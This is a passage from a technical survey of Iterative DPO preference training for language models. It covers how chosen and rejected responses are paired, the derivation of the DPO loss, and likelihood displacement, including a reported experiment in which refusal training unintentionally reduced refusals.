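| One deviation above | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| Two deviations above | 28.42 | – |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean, but when the highest-scoring response was the chosen one, rejecting an average response did almost as well. The large losses came from rejecting either the very worst response or one that was too good. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. If every question counted as a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% over 805 questions would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 7 to 11 points lost by rejecting the very worst response are much less likely to be chance.

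Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to overfitting, because the pairs with the highest and lowest scores produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They also argue theoretically that the loss function flattens as the score gap grows, which weakens the training signal. But this argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which depends only on changes in the policy's probabilities. At the start of training, those changes are zero for every pair, however far apart the scores are. A simpler explanation, though only a guess, is that the worst of several hundred responses is often broken in some obvious way, such as stopping mid-sentence. The policy would quickly learn to separate it from a good response and learn little else from the pair, which would fit the low training loss.

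The practical recipe uses the best of all $N$ responses as the chosen response and the worst of five random ones as the rejected response. The worst of five is meant to stand in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but on average it is only 1.16 below, and it is more than two below in only 11% of cases. The substitution probably works because the plateau is broad and five samples seldom reach the extreme tail.

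With this recipe, all four models improved as $N$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. A second reward model gave a similar curve, which eventually leveled off. But with 60,000 prompts, raising $N$ from 5 to 200 means generating 12 million responses instead of 300,000. On four academic benchmarks, the versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with 5 and 200 samples differed by no more than a point, so the extra samples seem to have improved little besides the AlpacaEval score.

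### What a large N leaves uncompared

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar give a different reason for caution about large $N$ in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. Their starting point is the probability that a particular response $y$ turns out to be the best of $N$. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and let $F_{\text{strict}}(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $N$ samples score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$. Subtracting the cases in which they all score strictly lower gives

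$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F_{\text{strict}}(y)^N,$$

provided that no two different responses have the same score.

Suppose the policy has four equally likely responses to a prompt, ranked from A (best) to D (worst). For A, $F$ is 1 and $F_{\text{strict}}$ is 0.75, so A is the chosen response with probability $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$ at $N = 4$ and $1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99$ at $N = 16$.

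| Chosen response | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 68% | 99% |
| B | 31% | 25% | 1% |
| C | 19% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| D | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The probabilities of being the worst response are the same in reverse order. At $N = 16$, 98% of sample sets contain both A and D, so almost every pair contrasts those two. B and C form a pair only when the samples include both of them and nothing else, which happens 12.5% of the time at $N = 2$, 5.5% at $N = 4$ and about once in 65,000 at $N = 16$. A model trained on the $N = 16$ pairs therefore gets ample evidence that A is better than D, but almost none about how B compares with C.

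In return, a larger $N$ widens the margins, meaning the differences between the rewards that a reward model learns for two responses. The mathematics is cleanest when the rejected response is a separate random draw from the policy. The learned reward of $y$ is then $\log\left(P_{\text{best}}(y)/\pi(y)\right)$ plus a constant, and the margin between a better response $y$ and a worse one $y'$ is

$$N \log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \text{a term that stays bounded as } N \text{ grows}.$$

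In the example, the margin between A and B rises from 1.0 at $N = 4$ to 4.6 at $N = 16$. A wide margin helps when data is scarce, because the reward model can make a larger error without reversing the order of the two responses. In ordinary best-versus-worst pairs, both responses come from the same set of samples, and no such formula holds exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that as $N$ grows, the rewards learned from these pairs approach those learned from independently drawn best and worst responses.

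The right $N$ therefore depends on which resource is scarce. If people label the pairs, labels are expensive, and a large $N$ makes each one more useful. If a program or a model labels them, it makes more sense to use a small $N$ and generate responses to more prompts. Iterative DPO with a reward model is the second case, which is an argument for a small $N$.

Their experiments support part of this. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, reward models trained with $N = 2$ were up to 10 points more accurate than those trained with $N = 8$. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, models trained with a small $N$ became as accurate as those trained with a larger $N$ as the number of pairs grew, but never more accurate. There, 2,048 pairs at $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at $N = 2$, but the pairs at $N = 2$ required generating half as many responses.

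The margin between two responses grows faster with $N$ when the policy often produces responses that rank between them. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by changing how often responses of different quality appeared in the data. For a safety dataset, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable responses, adding low-scoring responses improved the reward model and adding high-scoring ones made it much worse. Adding high-scoring responses also hurt for grade-school mathematics. Their explanation is that the reward model must learn to distinguish correct solutions from plausible wrong ones, and it gets less training on this when nearly all the samples are strong.

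All of these experiments measure how well a reward model ranks responses, so the paper doesn't show how the same choices affect a final policy or later rounds. DPO's loss has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, so the trade-off may well apply to policies trained with DPO too. Xiao and colleagues trained policies, so their results are more direct evidence.

### Random, filtered and rewritten responses

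Best-against-random pairing keeps the best response and draws the rejected one at random from the others. With five samples and normally distributed scores, the rejected response averages 0.29 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.16 under best-versus-worst pairing, and the average gap between the two responses shrinks from 2.33 to 1.45. In the Llama-3.1 experiment, best-versus-worst pairs produced better reward models when data was scarce, and the two methods did about equally well when it was plentiful.

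For policies, Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the rejected response at random would be reasonable but somewhat noisy. Rejecting an average response worked well. But about 16% of random draws from a large set of samples are more than one standard deviation above the mean, and policies got much worse when the rejected response came from that range.

A minimum-margin rule avoids that problem by discarding any pair whose scores are too close. Jiao and colleagues applied one to code, requiring a large difference in the share of tests passed. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines a minimum margin with absolute standards for each side of the pair. The model being trained answers questions about images, and a judge grades every response against a checklist specific to the question. A chosen response must earn full credit on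 the essential items, with at most one partial credit. A rejected response must fail an essential item or earn only partial credit on at least two. Of the remaining pairs, the method keeps up to four with the widest margins and uses no response more than twice.

When all the responses are poor, best-versus-worst pairing still chooses the least poor one. The absolute standard for chosen responses prevents this. The rules also favor wide margins, but only after both responses qualify. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 81.14 to 82.69 with the checklist method and fell to 75.82 when they filtered the responses by final outcome instead. The two methods differ in both scorer and filtering, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the pairing rules.

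Filtering can only select from responses the policy has written, but other methods take one of the two responses from another source. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which uses a reference answer from a fine-tuning dataset, such as one written by a person, as the chosen response and the policy's own answer as the rejected one. SPIN assumes the reference answer is better, so it needs no scorer. In the paper's experiments, the first round did about as well as DPO with 62,000 new preference examples, and the second round did better than DPO on most benchmarks.

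The fixed reference answers also limit the method, because once the policy writes answers like them, the two responses in each pair look alike and the training signal disappears. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified version of this setup, where good chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy supplies the rejected ones. It shows that DPO then amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

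*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes SynPO, a method that replaces the fixed answer with an improved rewrite. It starts from 18,000 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. Each round then has four steps.

1. The current policy answers the 18,000 prompts, and a copy of the initial model learns to turn those answers into GPT-4 Turbo's.
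2. The current policy answers 50,000 new prompts, which another copy of the initial model wrote from random keywords.
3. The rewriting model improves the new answers. Each improved answer becomes a chosen response, and the initial model's answer to the same prompt becomes the rejected one.
4. A small scoring model discards pairs with a small gap, and training restarts from the initial model on the data collected so far.

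Dong and colleagues also ran best-versus-worst pairing with five samples for the same number of rounds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Best versus worst of five, four rounds | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| Self-judging loop with the GPT-4 Turbo answers, four rounds | 26.1 | 24.8 |
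| SynPO, four rounds | 34.0 | 32.1 |

Much of the gap between SynPO and best-versus-worst pairing comes from GPT-4 Turbo. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers alone gave 20.1%, which is higher than the score after four rounds of best-versus-worst pairing without them. The self-judging loop in the table is a fairer comparison because it also had those answers, along with extra GPT-4 Turbo data that taught it to judge. SynPO beat it by 7 to 8 points. The choice of scorer also mattered. SynPO lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K from 34.7% to 31.1% but raised Llama's from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute this difference to the weaker scoring model they used to filter Mistral's pairs.

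Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *SGPO*, use a single model as both policy and rewriter, so that the rewrites stay close to what the policy could write on its own. To create training examples for rewriting, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve the policy's answers while changing as little text as possible and without exceeding the quality of a reference answer. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo chose its rewrites over the policy's answers 87% of the time and over the reference answers about half the time. After training on these examples, the policy rewrites its own answers given the reference answer, and DPO uses the rewrite as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. Lee and colleagues report gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 of up to 16 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to 6 for Llama-3-8B.

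In the two rewriting methods, Lee and colleagues aim for small, attainable improvements, while Dong and colleagues discard pairs unless the gap between the responses is large. Both groups report good results, but their methods also differ in training data and loss functions, so neither result shows how large the gap should be.

### Chosen quality or the size of the gap

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones has a limited effect. DPO's results changed little when they varied only the rejected responses, but improved consistently when they improved only the chosen ones. Improving both while keeping the quality gap between them constant also helped.

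Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) come close to the opposite conclusion in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposing that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than its own. To test this, they filtered a public preference dataset, removing every response from a model that was near or above the level of a small Llama 3 model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. Imitating the chosen responses in the filtered dataset lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

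To isolate the effect, Geng and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which they counted the bold section headings in each response from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model averaged 5.9 per response before training.

| Training | Headings per response afterward |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

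The model came to use far more headings than anything in its training data, until nearly every word was a heading. This supports the hypothesis and shows how far DPO can amplify a trait that separates chosen responses from rejected ones.

The effect is smaller for general quality. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter sibling raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. An earlier version of the policy can also supply the weaker answers, instead of a smaller model. At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter precursor of Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3's own preference data used much larger models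 and about $10,000 of GPT-4o grading. They conclude that the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses matters most, as long as the chosen responses are not much worse than those of the model being trained.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, and a theorem in Pan and colleagues' paper helps explain why. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and suppose that each pair combines independent draws from the two. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

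$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. Pan and colleagues point out that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$. The trained policy then copies the distribution of the chosen responses and can be no better than they are.

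The same formula predicts delta learning when the rejected responses are different. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response, and the policy gives the good one 80% of the time. The chosen responses in the data are good only 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40% of the time, so both are weaker than the policy's. With $\beta = 1$, the good response gets weight $(0.6/0.4) \times 0.8 = 1.2$ and the bad one gets $(0.4/0.6) \times 0.2 \approx 0.13$. The trained policy therefore gives the good response 90% of the time, while a policy that imitated the chosen responses would fall to 60%. If the rejected responses were as good as the policy's, at 80%, DPO would also lower the policy to 60%. The formula depends on the ratio of chosen to rejected quality, so neither determines the outcome by itself.

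The effect of the gap also depends on $\beta$, which is usually well below 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, so the policy in the example would almost always give the good response. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) works backward from a desired policy to the rejected responses that would produce it, assuming that the chosen responses come from the reference model. If the desired policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference does, then at $\beta = 0.1$ that response should appear among the rejected ones about 0.79 times as often as the reference produces it, up to a normalizing constant. In theory, a slight difference between the chosen and rejected distributions is enough when $\beta$ is small. Real training stops well short of the theoretical optimum and uses a finite number of noisy pairs, which may be why Xiao and colleagues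 needed a much wider gap.

Their 400-sample table helps check both positions because it varies the chosen and rejected responses separately, using responses from the policy itself. When the chosen response had the highest score, varying the rejected response between two standard deviations below the mean and the mean changed performance by less than a point, as Pan and colleagues would expect. With the same chosen responses, moving the rejected response up to two standard deviations above the mean lowered performance by about 20 points. The quality of rejected responses therefore matters little over a wide middle range but a great deal outside it.

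In a loop that samples from the current policy, the best response is usually better than the policy's average, so it meets Geng and colleagues' threshold on nearly every prompt. Drawing more samples then both improves the chosen response and widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so it is unclear which change caused any rise in performance. Xiao and colleagues' recipe comes closest to separating the two. It keeps the worst of five samples as the rejected response, and better chosen responses still helped, though the gains shrank as the number of samples grew.

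## How the loss changes the probabilities

DPO makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, but the chosen response's own probability often falls during training. This happens because of how the loss is derived and because all of a network's responses depend on the same weights.

### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of RLHF, a policy that earns high rewards without moving far from the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and a reward $r(x,y)$, the objective is

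$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from the reference, so a small $\beta$ allows large changes.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

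where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The policy affects only the second term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^{*}$ itself.

Suppose the reference model gives a good response, with reward 1, 20% of the time and a bad response, with reward 0, 80% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The good response gets weight $0.2 \times e^{2} \approx 1.48$ and the bad one keeps its weight of 0.8. These sum to $Z \approx 2.28$, so the best policy gives the good response about 65% of the time.

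For real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which no one can compute. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by writing the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the example, the log-ratio term is 0.59 for the good response and −0.41 for the bad one. Adding $\beta \log Z \approx 0.41$ to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

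The Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose between two options. It gives the probability that someone prefers $y^{+}$ to $y^{-}$ as $\sigma\left(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\right)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring $y^{+}$. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

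The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^{*}$ with the policy in training and adjusts its weights to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. For one pair, this means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right],$$

where $m$ is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form costs no generality. A log-ratio can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, and such constants change neither the preferences nor the best policy.

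The Bradley-Terry step suits human labels better than Iterative DPO. People who slightly prefer one response will sometimes pick the other, so a finite margin fits their labels best. A reward model picks the same response every time, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) compares alternatives that include IPO, which replaces the logarithm with a squared error and sets a fixed target for the margin.

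### How strongly each pair counts

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla \log \pi(y^{+} \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^{-} \mid x)\right].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down with equal weight. This weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is close to 1 when the policy has moved far toward the rejected response and close to 0 when it has moved far toward the chosen one.

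At the start of a round, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0. Every pair therefore has a margin of 0, a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and a weight of 0.5, however far apart its two scores were. The weights differ only once training has moved some pairs further than others. The table shows how they change when $\beta = 0.1$.

| Margin | Change in log-odds of chosen against rejected | Loss | Weight |
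|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | +6 | 0.437 | 0.35 |
| 1.8 | +18 | 0.153 | 0.14 |
| 4 | +40 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The third row is the bread example, where the odds rose by a factor of about 400. The pair still has 70% of its starting weight, so at this value of $\beta$ the weight doesn't slow training much until the odds have risen even further. The weight still matters, because Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without it can make the language model degenerate.

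The margin measures change from the reference, not which response is more probable now. Suppose early in the bread example, A has moved from −140 to −139.5 and C from −135 to −135.5. The margin is positive, but the policy is still about 55 times more likely to write C than A. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about the accuracy implied by the loss, the share of pairs for which the policy has raised the preferred response relative to the other. High accuracy in this sense doesn't mean the policy usually writes the better response.

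### Only the difference counts

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen response's log-probability from −50 to −52 and the rejected one's from −55 to −75. The margin is then $0.1 \times (-2 + 20) = 1.8$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.153 even though the chosen response becomes about 7 times less likely. Many other outcomes have the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability.

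| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −16 | 1.8 | 0.153 |
| 0 | −18 | 1.8 | 0.153 |
| −2 | −20 | 1.8 | 0.153 |
| −30 | −48 | 1.8 | 0.153 |

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training lowers the loss.

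A response with a log-probability of −50 has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so lowering it further frees almost no probability for other responses. The decline still matters because a change in the weights that makes one good explanation seven times less likely probably also affects thousands of similar explanations, which together may account for much of what the policy writes.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the KL penalty in the original objective, which covers all responses, doesn't ensure that the DPO loss will keep the probabilities of both responses in a pair from falling. The same loss also follows from a weaker objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the training data. Any optimal policy for the weaker objective cuts the probability of each response in a pair to at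 most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference value, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. That condition nearly always holds, because the data contain only two responses for a typical prompt.

### Why the chosen response falls

The loss permits the chosen response to fall, but this alone doesn't explain why it does. Imagine a policy that stores a separate adjustable number, or logit, for every possible response and converts these numbers into probabilities. A DPO step on one pair would raise the chosen response's logit by a small amount $\delta$, lower the rejected one's by $\delta$ and leave the rest alone. If $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are the two current probabilities, the log-probabilities change by approximately

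$$\begin{aligned}
\text{chosen:}\quad & \delta\,(1 - \pi^{+} + \pi^{-}),\\
\text{rejected:}\quad & -\delta\,(1 + \pi^{+} - \pi^{-}),\\
\text{any other response:}\quad & \delta\,(\pi^{-} - \pi^{+}).
\end{aligned}$$

The first expression is always positive because $\pi^{+}$ is less than 1, so such a policy would never show likelihood displacement on a single pair. For example, if the chosen response has probability 0.3, the rejected one has probability 0.2 and $\delta = 0.1$, the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 0.09, that of the rejected one falls by 0.11 and that of every other response falls by 0.01.

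In a real network, all responses depend on the same weights. Let $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a change in the weights would raise each one fastest. A small DPO step moves the weights along $g^{+} - g^{-}$, and the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{chosen:}\;\; \|g^{+}\|^2 - g^{+}\!\cdot g^{-}, \qquad \text{rejected:}\;\; g^{+}\!\cdot g^{-} - \|g^{-}\|^2.$$

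The gap between the two changes is $\|g^{+} - g^{-}\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin improves. But the chosen response falls whenever the overlap $g^{+}\!\cdot g^{-}$ is greater than $\|g^{+}\|^2$. Suppose there are only two weights, with $g^{+} = (1, 1)$ and $g^{-} = (2, 1)$. The step is then $(-1, 0)$, which lowers the chosen response by 1 and the rejected one by 2. Increasing the first weight raises both responses but raises the rejected one more, so the quickest way to separate them is to decrease that weight, which lowers both.

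Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *DPO-Shift*, using a Llama-3-8B model that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning. They tested it on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by various models. The overlap was positive for 71.4% of pairs. In those pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one, though not always by enough to cancel the loss's upward push on the chosen response.

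In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair barely changed the probability of an unrelated response but raised the probability of responses similar to the chosen one, an effect the paper calls semantic spillover. The gradients also change during training. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

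### When training to prefer "No" produces "Yes"

Razin and colleagues worked out what determines the overlap in a language model. The network converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding. If each response is a single token, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W^{+} - W^{-}$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Tokens whose vectors point in that direction gain the most.

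The table applies this to invented vectors for a model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never". The direction is $(2, 1) - (2, 2) = (0, -1)$.

| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 2) | −2 |
| Maybe | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Yes | (−2, −1) | +1 |

The first number represents disagreement. It is the same for "No" and "Never", so it cancels, and the step does not favor disagreement. Only an incidental difference between the two words remains, and in this case it raises the probability of "Yes".

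Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
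|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

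The biggest fall in the table was harmless, because Llama switched from "Yes" to the same word in lower case or with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses. Catastrophic displacement happened here only when the two trained words had similar meanings. Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, competition between training examples or the initial fine-tuning. These cannot be the whole explanation, because displacement occurred even with one prompt and one-token answers, and in models without the initial fine-tuning.

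For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^{+}$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the positions of the chosen response and $H^{-}$ is the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = H^{+}\!\cdot H^{-} - \|H^{+}\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the condition on gradients, overlap minus the chosen response's own squared length. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, the researchers trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. In every model, higher-scoring sets showed larger falls, and on the lowest-scoring sets the chosen responses became more probable. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their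 final hidden embeddings predicted the falls.

One of their experiments trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals on over 70% of prompts.

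| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training was meant only to increase refusals, and no example rewarded compliance over refusal. The models had learned to distinguish one refusal from another, and in the process refusals in general became less likely. The refusal rate fell both when training used only pairs of refusals and when it used only pairs in which both responses complied.

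### Pairs that a model writes itself

Razin and colleagues note that the refusal experiment resembles a round of Iterative DPO. Both responses in each pair come from the current model, so they tend to share structure, wording and many steps. A correct and an incorrect solution to a word problem may be identical up to a single multiplication.

Self-generated responses also tend to be probable already, so the chosen one has little room to rise. A token with probability 0.99 can gain at most about 0.01 in log-probability but can lose any amount. Such tokens also have small gradients, which makes the chosen response's gradient $g^{+}$ small. Training on the chosen response raises its log-probability in proportion to $\|g^{+}\|^2$, while training against the rejected one lowers it in proportion to $\|g^{+}\|$ if the two gradients point in similar directions. Shrinking $g^{+}$ therefore weakens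 the increase faster than the decrease.

The squeezing effect, a known problem, should be milder with self-generated pairs. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes earlier work on this effect, in which the push against the rejected response dominates the gradient and probability collects on the most likely token at each position. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which used a small model of 410 million parameters, the most severely suppressed responses were already improbable. A policy rarely samples such responses, but a response from a different model may well be improbable under the policy.

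The scorer also affects how similar the two responses in a pair are. If both responses are refusals, a judge that only labels responses as refusals or not would score them equally, and the prompt would produce no pair. A reward model would usually score them differently and so pair them. Drawing more than two samples should help in either case, because a larger set is more likely to include both a refusal and a compliant answer.

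Displacement can also carry over between rounds. With a new reference, changes in the next round are measured from the lowered probabilities, and nothing pushes them back toward their original values.

### When a fall does no harm

Displacement is common in successful training runs, and Razin and colleagues conclude that it is probably often benign for general instruction-following. Shi and colleagues suggest that a modest fall in the probability of the chosen responses can even help. They trained chat models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two other losses, and regularly had a reward model compare their answers to 433 prompts with those of other models. Making the chosen responses more probable improved results only up to a point. A curve fitted the relationship with about 25% less error than a straight line.

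Models that gave the chosen responses a higher probability were better at recalling facts. Those with slightly lower probabilities wrote more varied answers and did better on new prompts. Shi and colleagues identify two signs that the fall has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens:

- The entropy over these tokens, a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them, starts to decline. It normally rises as the chosen response's tokens lose their lead. A decline suggests that other tokens have overtaken them.
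- The total probability of these tokens shrinks, so the model samples more unlikely tokens. At the extreme, it may switch languages in the middle of an answer.

The amount of training also matters. Pipano and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, then measured its summaries' win rate against those of the starting model. After one pass through the data, the win rate was 51.8%, even though many chosen responses had become less probable. It fell to 45.0% after two passes and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen responses that became less probable during the first pass, 99.63% continued to do so in each of the next three. Iterative DPO usually uses new prompts each round, which should limit this damage.

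The effect probably depends most on the task. An open-ended question has thousands of good answers, so probability that leaves one of them often goes to another. A mathematics problem has few correct solutions and many wrong ones, so probability that leaves a correct solution is more likely to go to a wrong one. This may be why adding an NLL term improved Pang, Yuan and colleagues' results on GSM8K so much.

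The chosen response's log-probability is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. Iterative DPO provides a more direct check, because each round samples from the new policy and scores the results. If the average score on comparable prompts has dropped, the displacement was harmful, at least as measured by the scorer.

### Supporting the chosen response

The NLL term adds an upward push on the chosen response that doesn't depend on the margin $m$. The DPO loss pushes the chosen response up with strength $\beta\sigma(-m)$, where $\beta = 0.1$. For a 200-token response, an NLL term with weight 1, averaged over the tokens, adds a constant 1/200 to that strength.

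| Margin | Push from DPO | Push from the NLL term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The NLL term starts ten times weaker than DPO's push and ends up almost three times stronger. In the two-weight example, if the gradients stayed the same, the chosen response's probability would keep falling until the margin reached 2.2 and then recover. So the NLL term limits displacement but doesn't rule it out.

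This term brings back the drawbacks of imitation. The policy copies the chosen response's flaws along with its strengths, and the term keeps pushing up that response's probability even when it is already very high, which may reduce variety. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this can hurt open-ended writing. Even so, they list Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models whose developers used such a term.

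Yang and colleagues keep the DPO loss but reduce the influence of the rejected response. Their method, DPO-Shift, multiplies its log-ratio by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$m_{\text{shift}} = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - f\,\log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right].$$

Under DPO, lowering both log-probabilities by 100 leaves the margin unchanged. With $f = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the same change reduces the margin by 0.5, which raises the loss. If $f$ is above 1, a shared decline increases the margin, so training can lower the loss by making both responses less and less likely. When Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$, the model soon produced unreadable text.

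DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$ gave held-out chosen responses much higher probabilities than DPO did, with a perplexity of 4.5 compared with 19.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. However, decreasing $f$ also weakens the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, so the policy separates fewer pairs correctly.

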